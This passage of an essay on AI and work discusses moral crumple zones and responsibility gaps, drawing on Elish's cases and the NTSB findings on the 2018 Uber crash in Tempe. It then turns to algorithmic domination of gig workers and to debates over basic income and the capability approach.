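Matthias worried that people would have nobody to blame. In practice they usually blame someone, often the worker nearest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares this worker to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* instead protects the technological system, and the people behind it, at the expense of a worker who had only limited control.

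In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after its operators shut off the emergency pumps that were cooling it. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made matters worse, but a valve had also jammed open, no instrument in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water, and the substitute reading they relied on was wrong. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

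Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and handed control to pilots who spent most of their flights monitoring computers. One of them pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The wings soon met the air at such a steep angle that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

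Elish blames a contradiction in how regulators and engineers treat pilots. They regard automation as safer than people until something goes wrong, and then expect pilots to take over at once, with skills that have faded from lack of use. US federal rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, as they did before computers took over much of the control.

Workers do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The machine displayed an error indicating that it had not delivered a dose, so only patients' reports of pain could alert the technicians that it had. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones form most easily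 right after a dramatic accident, when reporters need an explanation and a worker has visibly done something wrong. She explains convincingly how this happens, but a handful of famous accidents is not enough to establish how often it happens in ordinary workplaces.

### The death in Tempe

Elish opens her paper with the Uber crash in Arizona, the best-known case of a worker taking the blame for an AI system. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crossing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never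 correctly predicted her path. It calculated that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could reduce the force of a crash but not prevent it, and relied on the operator to act instead.

The car was a Volvo whose own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. In simulations of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, Volvo's braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

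The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, against company rules. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. She had completed a three-week training programme and had driven this route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB found that she had a clear view of Herzberg and would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been paying attention.

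The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed three failings at Uber as contributing causes: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against *automation complacency*. Automation complacency is the loss of vigilance that typically comes from supervising a machine that seldom fails. The NTSB attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's test division had no safety department or formal safety plan. It filmed its operators but rarely looked at the recordings, although it had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the year before the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one, while its competitor Cruise kept two. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's weak oversight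 of testing.

Within days, as Elish records, the Tempe police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but that the operator might face charges. In 2019, prosecutors said they had found no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. The operator, the only person convicted over Herzberg's death, pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

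The operator was partly at fault, not just a crumple zone. She knew the rule and could have watched the road, but chose to watch a television show. Her fault does not excuse anyone else. Managers at Uber knew that some operators used their phones, had the means to catch them, and still removed the colleague who might have noticed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Uber is partly morally culpable for testing unsafe features on public roads, and that the Arizona authorities are too, because they allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies.

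The Tempe death is therefore a poor example of Matthias's responsibility gap. Several people had enough knowledge and control to share responsibility for it, but only the person in the driver's seat was held criminally liable.

### How people assign blame

Juries and reporters may not be unusual in this. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), David Abbink, a professor of human-robot interaction, says that people hold a driver responsible for a crash even when they know the driver could not reasonably have prevented it.

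Researchers at Delft tested this in a 2022 online experiment with 250 people, 12 of whom they excluded for failing attention checks. Each participant read about a partly automated car that had driven well for a long time, then suddenly required its driver to take over. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. In one of the story's five versions, the driver had been paying attention. In the other four, the driver had been distracted for seconds or minutes, by either the entertainment system or a wandering mind. Participants rated the driver's awareness and ability to take control on 100-point scales, then rated how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were.

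Participants rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower for awareness than attentive ones, and they thought drivers they considered less aware were less able to take control. Yet they gave distracted drivers about 10 points more blame, although this estimate was very imprecise, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.3 to 21.5 points. They blamed drivers whose minds had wandered no less than those who had been using the entertainment system. None of the blame moved to the manufacturer or the car when the driver was less able to intervene. In the statistical model, the manufacturer's share of responsibility was about 56 points below the driver's, and the car's was about 65 points below.

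Many participants reasoned that the driver had chosen to use such a car and should have known what it required. This argument is respectable and resembles the one for blaming a drunk driver, but it depends on drivers being able to stay alert if they try. Research on supervising automation suggests that people cannot do so for long. The researchers did not tell participants this, and some might have judged differently had they known. Most participants had little or no experience of partly automated cars; 137 said they never drove one and 64 said they rarely did.

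The drivers in these stories were not at work. An employee usually drives whatever the employer provides, on the employer's schedule, so the argument from choice is weaker. The experiment did not test whether people would take this into account when judging an employee.

### Is there really a gap?

If enough people were responsible for Herzberg's death, perhaps enough people are responsible in every such case, and the only difficulty is identifying them. Several philosophers hold a view like this. The handbook chapter *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* distinguishes them from those who accept that responsibility gaps exist but see little reason for concern.

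Johannes Himmelreich argues that the case for a responsibility gap in autonomous weapons wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether the weapons cause harm. Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapons, and can be responsible because they are in command. By the same reasoning, an employer who introduces scheduling software is responsible for what it does to the staff. Those who believe there is a gap can accept most of this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, for example, blame managers who knowingly deploy unpredictable systems. But they would add that being in command does not make someone responsible if they have been misled or know too little, as when a site manager believes a supplier's false claim that its software adjusts for wet floors. The supplier may well be to blame in such a case, but if its staff made an honest mistake too, a gap remains.

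Daniel Tigard argues that there is no responsibility gap, because holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology as it has to much else. People can demand explanations and corrections as well as assign blame. That is true, but someone has to be able to meet those demands. A call-centre manager who cannot see how the software scores an agent's calls cannot explain the scores to the agent, even if the agent is flexible about what explanation she will accept.

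Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, puts the burden on pessimists to say exactly when gaps occur and why anyone should worry about them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's analysis of four gaps partly meets this challenge by tying each gap to particular causes and harms. But they give no measurements to show that people who expect to escape blame take less care, so Königs's doubt still applies to that harm. Their case is stronger for accountability, because a patient who cannot get an explanation has already lost something, whether or not safety suffers.

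A different kind of sceptic compares AI with older technology. Bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took proper care, and society accepts this. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that it can accept AI failures too if engineers make the risk to each person as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that nobody yet knows what proper care means for systems that many parties influence and none fully understands. They also don't want engineers alone to settle this question, and point out that English courts no longer rely only on doctors' opinions to decide whether another doctor was negligent.

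John Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and making them weighs heavily on people. A hospital manager with one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it might be glad to leave the decision to a machine, and Danaher counts that relief as a real benefit. His argument is humane, but the family of the patient who did not get the bed will want to know why, and somebody chose the priorities that the machine applied. The hospital could accept a culpability gap without an accountability gap by relieving the manager of blame for the individual decision while still requiring a named person to explain and defend those priorities.

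Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp think the debate should be about missing control rather than missing responsibility. When an autonomous machine causes harm, they argue, either nobody did anything wrong and blame is out of place, or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. Responsibility is not missing in either case, but control can be. A *control gap* exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable because it lacks the guidance control that people should have built into it. The Tempe case fits this description well. The car could not reliably recognise a pedestrian away from a crossing and would not brake in an emergency, and both were true on every trip before anyone died.

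This proposal focuses on what people should fix before an accident, which would probably do more for safety than a better theory of blame. It does not fully replace the other concepts. A diagnostic system might be safe enough to have no control gap and still leave a doctor unable to explain a diagnosis. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is as hard here as it was for Simpson and Müller. Veluwenkamp has since proposed, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Roughly, the first means trouble knowing who is responsible, and the second means control that is not where it should be. Investigators in Tempe had little trouble knowing who was responsible, since they could say quite precisely what the operator, the company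 and the state had each failed to do.

### What workers can fairly answer for

Both sides of this debate can agree that workers should not be responsible for more than they can actually control. Abbink and his Delft colleagues state this as a rule that responsibility should be proportional to a person's ability and authority. The hard part is judging control by the conditions of the job rather than by whether the worker had a brake pedal or an "override" button.

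If the Tempe operator had left her phone at home and watched the road conscientiously for hours before her mind wandered for the same six seconds, she would have broken no rule, and would have failed at something few people can do for a whole shift. The car, the road and the brake pedal would be the same, but most of the responsibility would belong to the managers who assigned that task to one person alone. The actual operator deserves more blame because she gave up control she could have kept.

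When an individual worker is not to blame, someone may still need to take responsibility. For opaque AI in health care, Nyholm and Lang suggest that those involved should voluntarily take some responsibility for harms even where they are not strictly blameworthy. A hospital or software company can do this freely and has the resources to do so, but a junior nurse can hardly refuse when her manager asks her to "take ownership" of an AI's recommendations. For her, the proposal could create the crumple zone that Elish describes.

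Workers managed by software can be in the same position even when they aren't operating anything. The warehouse picker who gets a warning for falling behind on a wet floor, for example, is held responsible for missing a target he did not set and could not safely meet.

Employers can also correct a mismatch between responsibility and control by giving workers more control instead of less responsibility. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each test car and began to monitor the operators' attention in real time. Both measures made it more realistic to expect someone to notice a pedestrian, but the monitoring also put the operators under constant watch.

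## Can a system be under human control and still take away workers' freedom?

Uber's closer monitoring of its test operators strengthened human control of the cars, but whether it reduced the operators' freedom depends on what freedom at work means. Philosophers who write about AI and labour use three ideas of it, which lead to different conclusions about ordinary cases.

### Three ideas of freedom and one courier

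Imagine a courier who delivers meals by bicycle for an app. She logs on when she likes and may refuse any job. The app sets the price of each delivery, which changes through the day, and it can close her account if her ratings fall too low.

On the most familiar view, people are free when nobody interferes with them. By that standard, the courier is free as long as her account stays open, because nobody forces her to log on and she can turn down an offer if the price is low. Closing her account might count as interference, although a defender of the company could reply that it has only stopped buying her services, as any customer can.

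Republican political theory (unrelated to the American party) defines freedom as the absence of domination. A slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment. *Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas, 2025) explains that republicans regard people as free only if they control any interference they might face. The courier is unfree by this definition even if her account stays open for ten years and the prices are good, because the company could cut the prices or close the account tomorrow and she could do nothing about it.

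Kate Vredenburgh, in *Freedom at Work* (2022), takes a further idea of freedom from Hegel. She imagines a perfectly just society run by an algorithm so complex that nobody can tell why its decisions are just. Citizens know the decisions are just only because a trustworthy oracle foretold it. Many people feel that this society still lacks something. Vredenburgh thinks it lacks the freedom to understand the institutions that shape one's life well enough to endorse or resist them. This freedom has value even when the truth is unpleasant, just as it is better to know that a friend is only pretending to be one.

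The courier can have this freedom without reading the app's code, because people can often judge an institution from its purpose and general rules. When Indiana automated its welfare system, the number of denied applications doubled to more than a million in three years. The software labelled any error in the paperwork "failure to cooperate", and Vredenburgh thinks that knowing this rule helps show that the system served to police and punish poor residents. The courier would similarly need to know whether her app sets her prices by demand or by her own past willingness to accept low offers, for example, and what happens to couriers who fall ill.

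Vredenburgh therefore considers isolation and managerial control a greater threat than technical complexity. A courier who works alone has few colleagues to compare prices with, and one who gets her orders from notifications has no manager to ask about them. People paid to label images may not know that they are helping to build a database, let alone what it is for.

If the company published its rules in full, the courier would gain much of this freedom, even if their pay stayed the same and their account was no safer. Vredenburgh accepts that transparency cannot make it rational to identify with a job that has a bad purpose. But workers who understand how a company treats them can also see that others are in the same position, which gives them a basis for acting together.

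### The argument that algorithms help companies dominate workers

Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, apply the republican idea to ride-hailing and food delivery. Their argument has roughly these premises:

1. One agent dominates another if it can interfere with the other's choices in ways the other cannot control.
2. Removing an option is interference, and so is attaching a penalty to it.
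3. The owners and managers of these companies can interfere with workers in this way, because they control what workers know, which tasks they get, and how the company rewards or punishes them.
4. Software exercises much of this power directly, by sending instructions that no person has to interpret first.
5. The software lets the company interfere more often, and in finer detail, than human supervisors could.

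The first four premises imply that the workers are subject to what Muldoon and Raekstad call algorithmic domination. The fifth implies that they are more dominated than they would be under human supervisors.

The premise about penalties matters because these apps rarely forbid anything. Suppose a courier can turn down a long trip but gets worse offers if she does. She can still refuse, but the penalty makes refusing less attractive. Muldoon and Raekstad, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, hold that the company has interfered with her choice even if she refuses anyway.

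Muldoon and Raekstad's evidence about the software comes from studies of a few platforms, chiefly Uber and Deliveroo. In a 2016 study by Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark, Uber drivers could see a passenger's average rating before accepting a trip, but not the destination, so they could not tell whether the trip was worth taking. Real-time price changes let a company influence when workers log on and off and what they do while logged on. Customers also have power over drivers, who can lose their jobs over low ratings. Drivers in another study feared for their work once their rating dropped below 4.7. Muldoon and Raekstad give no measurements of how much human supervisors interfere in similar jobs, so the claim that software makes domination worse is plausible but unproven. The claim that the company dominates its workers does not depend on that claim.

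The argument also doesn't require the software itself to dominate workers. Muldoon and Raekstad mention a fictional legislator who sets up a regime enforced by automata and dies soon afterwards, and they leave open whether machines with nobody behind them can dominate people. A company's system always has people behind it, because the owners and managers chose it and keep it in use. On this account, they dominate the workers even if the system runs without their help.

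A company that raised couriers' pay and allowed more time for deliveries would be using its power better, but couriers would still depend on its continuing to do so. Worker ownership might help. CoopCycle, a European federation of worker-owned delivery co-operatives, has its own dispatch software. It matches couriers to orders by location, much as a commercial app does, but the couriers can decide together what it should aim for. Christiaens (2024) also favours worker-owned platforms but warns that they face serious challenges as an alternative to the ordinary gig economy. Muldoon and Raekstad worry that commercial rivals will undercut co-operatives, and that managers inside a co-operative may come to dominate members who do not use their votes.

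Some republican theorists reject the premise that bosses have uncontrolled power over workers. Pettit and Robert Taylor think that a competitive labour market or a basic income can give workers considerable control, because an employer has little power over people who can easily leave. Muldoon and Raekstad note that they and Pettit agree about what freedom means but disagree about how the economy works. How much uncontrolled power a boss has over a courier therefore depends largely on how easily the courier can leave.

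### Flexibility, exit and voice

Defenders of platform work say that it makes people freer. In *Freedom, domination and the gig economy*, Hickson (2023) describes their argument that it removes constraints on when, where and how people sell their labour, and so gives them more authorship of their working lives. Hickson argues that this view of freedom hides serious threats to gig workers' liberty, but the benefit it describes is real. A student can work for two hours between lectures without asking anyone's permission, which a restaurant with fixed shifts would not allow. Muldoon and Raekstad concede that workers enjoy choosing when to log on and when to stop. A courier with accounts on three apps can also leave any one of them in seconds.

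Platforms differ widely in how much choice they give workers. *Algorithmic control* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, presents a survey of almost 4,000 people in 15 member states who work remotely through online platforms, for example as software developers, teachers or microtaskers. Only about 28% could choose their tasks freely, and half of these were intensively monitored once they started a task. Another 43% had little choice of tasks and worked under heavy surveillance, rankings and sanctions. Between 20% and 27% used platforms that immediately suspended or closed accounts for poor performance, but about a third faced no performance sanctions. The survey did not cover couriers, so it does not show how much choice they have.

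Older workers in the survey faced less control. Among those aged 50 to 65, 38% reported screen monitoring, compared with 57% of those aged 18 to 34. Eurofound suggests that older workers may be using their experience and reputations to find less controlling platforms. If so, the option of leaving mainly protects workers whom other clients already want to hire.

Capasso (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, argues that most workers have too much to lose by leaving or complaining. She uses two terms that the economist Albert Hirschman introduced in 1970, *exit* for leaving an organisation and *voice* for trying to change it by speaking up. Either should limit an employer's power. An employer who fears resignations has a reason to treat staff well, and one who has to justify decisions cannot easily act on a whim.

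Workers who leave may have to retrain or take worse-paid work, especially when automation is changing the whole trade. If other employers use similar systems, they will be subject to the same kind of control in their next job. Leaving also doesn't change the rules for those who stay. Capasso adds that people often adapt to a system instead of avoiding it. For example, some job applicants with non-Western names Westernise their profiles in the hope of getting past screening software. Each such concession may be too small to fight over, but together they may greatly affect someone's life. The philosopher Tom O'Shea calls this micro-domination.

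A universal basic income, which Pettit supports, would make it easier for workers to leave their jobs. Capasso objects that although it protects people from having to work, bosses keep the same powers over those who stay. She cites Alex Gourevitch's argument that a basic income cannot replace the social ties and creative work that people give up with a job, and does not give workers more power in everyday disagreements. That last point seems too quick, because a boss who knows that the staff can afford to quit has some reason to give way on small matters too. Still, threatening to resign is a poor way to get a score corrected, and workers can't do it often.

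Workers can also be penalised for speaking up. Deliveroo's Italian operation used a system called Frank, which scored riders on reliability and participation and could exclude those with low scores from the group that had priority for future work. Frank did not distinguish between late cancellations for trivial reasons and those due to a strike, an illness, a disability or a duty to care for someone. A rider who went on strike could therefore lose future hours. Unions sued Deliveroo, and a Bologna court ruled in December 2020 that the system was discriminatory. Deliveroo had to compensate the unions, but according to Capasso the algorithm did not change.

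Capasso's examples show that workers can lose a lot through exit or voice, but they don't measure how much, and several concern bias in hiring more than what workers lose by leaving. Donoghue (2025), in *Freedom under algorithms*, cites a 2023 survey of 810 Uber and Lyft drivers in California that gives some idea. Driving was the main source of income for 81% of them. After the companies suspended or closed drivers' accounts, 18% lost their cars and 12% lost their homes. A legal advocacy group and a drivers' organisation ran the survey, so it may have attracted drivers with grievances. Even so, a driver whose main income comes from this work can hardly use exit to keep the company in check.

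Capasso's preferred remedy is workplace democracy, in which workers have an equal part in making the rules. Like a complaint, this is a form of voice, but an employer cannot simply ignore it. More modest forms seem to help too. In the British call centres that Social Europe described, workers felt less negative about AI scoring where they could challenge their scores and managers could correct mistakes. For republicans, it would matter whether a worker could insist on a correction or only ask for one.

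### Would a human boss leave workers freer?

Republican theorists object to a boss's uncontrolled power whether a person or a program exercises it. Donoghue, however, argues that workers are less free under an algorithmic manager than under a human one. He starts from the idea that free people shape their lives through their choices, which they can do only if they can reasonably foresee the results. For example, someone who orders the healthiest dish every day but always gets a random one cannot eat healthily through their choice of dish.

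Donoghue sees part of the problem as technical. A machine-learning system that adapts well to new conditions also tends to be hard to predict, so a decision that earned a courier a bonus last week may earn nothing this week. Explaining the result to her afterwards is little help, because she needed to know it before she decided, and the model may have changed again by the time she gets the explanation.

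Software also lacks the shared social understanding that helps people predict one another. An Amazon Flex courier told Donoghue that, during a difficult first shift in central London, they took about a dozen parcels back to the depot rather than ring doorbells late at night. The next day, Amazon sent an apparently automated email saying that it expected couriers to try to deliver every parcel. The courier replied asking for leniency as a beginner and got much the same answer. Many human managers would have understood the decision without an explanation, and the courier could have relied on that when making it.

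Human managers can be unfair and unpredictable too. Donoghue replies that workers can at least learn to handle a difficult person, for example by waiting for the boss to be in a better mood before asking for time off. This is true, but republicans regard having to study a master's moods as a typical sign of domination.

Some software is more predictable than any person. In the imaginary warehouse with the fixed target, all pickers know exactly what will happen if they slow down. Donoghue's argument therefore applies to opaque systems that keep adapting, not to algorithmic management in general.

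His evidence also mixes the effect of having a human manager with the effect of being an employee. The couriers he interviewed who worked under algorithms were independent contractors, with little protection if an app closed their accounts. Those who worked under human managers were employees, with unions, grievance procedures and employment tribunals. The employees may have felt more secure because of those protections rather than because their boss was human. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare people with the same legal status.

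Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) comes closer to this, because it covers only employees. It uses a 2024 survey in which 19% of EU employees said a computer program monitored their performance, 18% said one allocated their tasks, and 10% said one set their working hours. These employees reported higher demands at work and were more likely to experience job strain, which Eurofound defines as demands that exceed the resources a worker has to meet them. The link with strain was strongest for automated scheduling and performance monitoring, and weakest for task allocation.

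Employees who had both performance monitoring and job strain reported more exhaustion, more work-family conflict, and less engagement than the two factors would predict separately, although the extra association was small. Automated scheduling was associated with slightly milder effects among employees with strained jobs, but this result was only marginally statistically significant.

These findings are associations, and employers may introduce monitoring where work is already intense. The survey also compared employees monitored by a program with employees not monitored by a program, so it does not show whether a human supervisor with a stopwatch would have been any better. Strain also differs from unfreedom, since a surgeon who runs her own department may be exhausted, and a courier with a generous app may be relaxed but still dominated. The findings are more useful as a warning against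 treating all algorithmic management alike, since a program that allocates tasks seems to affect people quite differently from one that scores them.

### When control belongs to the employer

Suppose the delivery company now fixes everything that the theory of meaningful human control would criticise. Its head of operations understands the pricing model thoroughly. When she wants more couriers out in the rain, the app raises its prices for wet evenings, and when she wants a smaller workforce, it closes the lowest-rated couriers' accounts. The system tracks her reasons, and its behaviour is easy to trace to her. She is competent and willing to answer for the results. But the couriers cannot overrule her or vote on the prices, and most cannot afford to leave.

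Muldoon and Raekstad do not discuss tracking or tracing, but their argument leads to the objection that a company can have excellent control of its software and still dominate its workforce. Meaningful human control concerns how a system relates to the people who guide it and answer for it, while domination concerns how those people relate to everyone they manage through it. The reverse is also possible, since the members of a co-operative might jointly own an app that none of them understands. Better control may even make domination more effective, as it could for the call-centre manager who can clearly see every score. Obeying privacy law would not solve the problem either. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* points out that a system can comply with data-protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets.

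Veluwenkamp's proposal that systems should track good reasons, not just what somebody wants, would rule out many abuses. An app that responded to every good reason would pay couriers fairly and never close an account unjustly. But if the head of operations could change its settings without asking anyone, the couriers would still depend on that person's goodwill, like the slave with a kind master.

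A natural reply is that a system should have to track workers' reasons too. This would extend the theory without replacing any of it, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven left open whose reasons are relevant. Deliveroo could have made Frank treat illness, caring duties and strikes differently from a change of plan. Riders would be better off, but Deliveroo would still decide which excuses counted and could drop one later.

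In 1997 Pettit held that power over people does not dominate them if something forces whoever holds it to track their interests. By 2012 he required that the people themselves control that power. Software that merely happens to respond to riders' reasons meets neither standard, because nothing stops the company from switching the response off. A law or a union agreement could stop it, and might satisfy the 1997 definition. It would satisfy the 2012 definition only if riders had a share in making and enforcing it. The right to strike is a special case among workers' reasons, because a system that does not penalise strikers protects their power to bargain over everything else.

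Another answer to the objection is to make non-domination a separate requirement. Capasso argues for this standard at work, and Maas wants developers to "design for non-domination" in areas such as health care and public administration. According to Maas, those who build and deploy AI have power partly because they have the right to make the decisions and partly because the technology is opaque, which makes it hard to hold them to account. Social structures add to this power by leaving the people affected with few means to challenge them. More explainable software would solve only part of the problem, so Maas wants designers to consider law, politics and the economy too.

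Non-domination works better as a separate test than as a third condition of meaningful human control, alongside tracking and tracing. It requires that the people a system manages can contest and limit the power of those who control it, which is a good requirement for a workplace. But if it were part of the definition, no weapon could count as under meaningful human control, however carefully its commander used it, because no army gives enemy soldiers a say over the weapons it fires at them. The condition could also conflict with tracing. If managers, couriers and a union set prices jointly, it may be harder to find one person who understands the system and answers for it. Employers and unions would see such conflicts more clearly if they applied the test separately.

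Santoni de Sio's 2024 book, *Human Freedom in the Age of AI*, treats control as a social and political matter. Capasso cites it to support the view that workers can lose power even when no identifiable person dominates them. She also cites its criticism of basic income as a fatalistic remedy that does nothing for workers' real independence. In one respect this approach only develops the 2018 theory, which already counted staff, rules and surroundings as parts of a system, so a collective agreement can be part of what makes an app respond to couriers' reasons.

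But it also changes the question, because a political theory of control has to specify who should decide whose reasons are relevant, and neither tracking nor tracing does that. The two older conditions are still useful, but in a smaller role. If couriers win a say over prices, they can use tracking to check whether the app follows the agreement, and tracing to identify who must answer if it does not.

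How much tracing helps workers depends partly on who dominates them. Muldoon and Raekstad think the owners and managers are easy to identify. If so, tracing gives couriers a person to negotiate with. Capasso thinks power over workers usually comes from many employers, technologies and social norms at once, so a manager who accepts full responsibility may be able to change very little. The courier's case fits Muldoon and Raekstad's view better, because one company sets her prices and can close her account. Capasso's view is more convincing where an employer buys its software from a supplier, as in the call centres that Social Europe described. Many managers there seemed to have only a limited understanding of the algorithms used to evaluate their staff.

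## What does justice at work require beyond compensation for lost jobs?

Couriers who win a say over their prices can still lose their jobs to delivery robots. The most ambitious proposal for helping them is a universal basic income, a regular payment that everyone receives whether or not they work. In *The future of work*, Santoni de Sio, Almeida and van den Hoven (2024) argue that justice requires more than compensation. They want society to deliberate about which AI technologies companies develop. They also want people to judge a technology by its effects on particular individuals and on particular practices, such as medicine or science, and to recognise human mental capacities as part of the capital from which AI businesses draw value.

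### Why a basic income may not be enough

A basic income does not change who chooses the technology. Companies still decide what to build, employers still decide which jobs to automate, and the state sends money to everyone, including those who lost out. In *Preventing Technological Unemployment by Widening our Understanding of Capital and Progress*, Naastepad and Houghton Budd (2019) call this kind of remedy "after-the-fact" morality. Santoni de Sio, Almeida and van den Hoven prefer Responsible Innovation, in which society governs how AI develops through inclusive and deliberate judgement.

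Their proposal assumes that people can choose how automation proceeds, an assumption that Celentano (2023) defends in *Labor automation for fair cooperation*. She says automation results from human choices, mostly investments meant to cut labour costs and raise productivity, although public debate often treats it like a natural disaster. Citizens can therefore ask whether automation is fair to workers, just as they can ask whether a tax is fair.

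Suppose a warehouse owner can choose between two systems that save the same amount of money. One lifts the heavy boxes and lets the pickers plan their own routes. The other plans every step and leaves the lifting to the pickers. A basic income would be the same with either system, but the pickers' jobs would be very different. People who deliberated about the technology could consider that difference before the owner bought either system.

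It is less clear who would deliberate and how they would enforce their decisions. A Dutch citizens' panel could not stop an American company from building anything, but it could have more influence over what Dutch hospitals and employers buy. Many choices that affect workers, such as whether pickers plan their own routes, are made at that stage. The Institute for the Future of Work's *An egalitarian future of work* similarly calls for policy that redistributes power over technology itself, rather than correcting later effects such as the division of profit between capital and labour.

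### What defenders of basic income reply

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs has promoted basic income since 1982, and he does not see it mainly as compensation. In *Basic income and the freedom to lead a good life*, Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2018) define it as a cash income paid to each individual, rich or poor, with no obligation to work. They suggest thinking of an amount around a quarter of a country's GDP per person, which was roughly $1,100 a month in the United States in 2014.

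A basic income makes it easier to accept a job because everyone gets it. Suppose a state guarantees a single person 1,000 euros a month, and she earns 400 from part-time work. A typical means-tested scheme cuts her benefit by 400, so she still has only 1,000. With a basic income of 1,000, she would have 1,400 before tax.

Because basic income comes with no obligation, it also makes unpleasant jobs easier to refuse. Employers who could not fill such a job would have to automate it, improve it or pay more for it. Van Parijs and Vanderborght can therefore answer the charge that basic income arrives too late, because it would affect which jobs employers automate and give them most reason to automate the ones nobody wants.

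According to EU Scream's *Freedom in the Age of the Algorithm*, an experiment funded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave 1,000 people in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month between 2020 and 2023. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group, but did not end up in better jobs. This counts against the idea that money alone makes workers choosier. The experiment didn't test the effect on employers, who had no reason to improve a job because a few local applicants had extra income for three years.

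Van Parijs also has an argument for basic income that does not depend on job loss. Most of the income in a rich society comes from the ingenuity and labour of earlier generations and other advantages that nobody now alive created. Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2019), in *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable*, regard this income as a common inheritance in which everyone has a presumptively equal share. They say their case is "emphatically not" based on robots suddenly taking tens of millions of jobs, though they think technical change strengthens it.

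By 2026 Van Parijs was giving technology more weight. In Le Monde's *Pour éviter que l'IA ne crée de l'exclusion* (2026), he says that technological change is accelerating massively and that nobody now seems to believe growth will make up for the lost jobs. He wants to combine basic income with lifelong training, so that people can cut their hours or take a break to retrain before their skills become useless. States would have to tax capital more to pay for this. But capital moves easily, and the technology companies gaining most are concentrated in the United States, so people elsewhere will have no control over that wealth. Van Parijs also does not accept basic income in exchange for letting companies do as they like. EU Scream reports that he considers Altman's recent proposals deeply flawed. They offer the public a share of AI's gains in exchange for innovation without limits.

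The two sides are therefore closer than the phrase "beyond basic income" suggests, but they still disagree about whether the power to refuse work is enough. That power helps people escape bad jobs. It does much less for a translator who loves her work and whose agency replaces her with software, because she has no offer to refuse. Only a say over the technology, or over the agency's use of it, would help her keep the job. *Human Freedom in the Age of AI* (Santoni de Sio, 2024) covers both subjects, with a chapter on basic income followed by one on the "design stance" in the ethics of technology.

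### What can each person actually do?

Many theories of justice follow John Rawls in measuring people's shares of "primary goods", such as income, wealth, rights and opportunities. As *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) explains, Amartya Sen objected in a 1979 lecture that this measure ignores differences between people and their circumstances. For example, someone who uses a wheelchair may need more money to get to work than someone who doesn't.

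Sen proposed looking at what people are able to do and be. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) sets out his distinction between functionings, or what a person achieves, and capabilities, or what a person could achieve. Someone who fasts and someone who starves are both badly nourished, but the one who fasts could eat.

Santoni de Sio, Almeida and van den Hoven apply their framework to the platform economy, among other cases. A focus on capabilities there takes account of what each worker can actually do with the opportunities on offer. For example, two couriers might use the same app on the same terms. One is 22 and healthy. The other has a bad knee and collects her daughter from school at three, while the app pays most for afternoon deliveries in the hilly part of town. They have the same formal opportunities and rates of pay, and a basic income would give them equal sums, but only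 the younger courier can earn a living from the app. To treat them fairly, the company might have to offer flat routes or spread its bonuses over the day.

Capabilities also cover things that are hard to measure in money. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* lists taking part in a strike as an example of a functioning that someone might value. Deliveroo riders were formally free to strike, but the company's scoring system, Frank, put those who did at a disadvantage.

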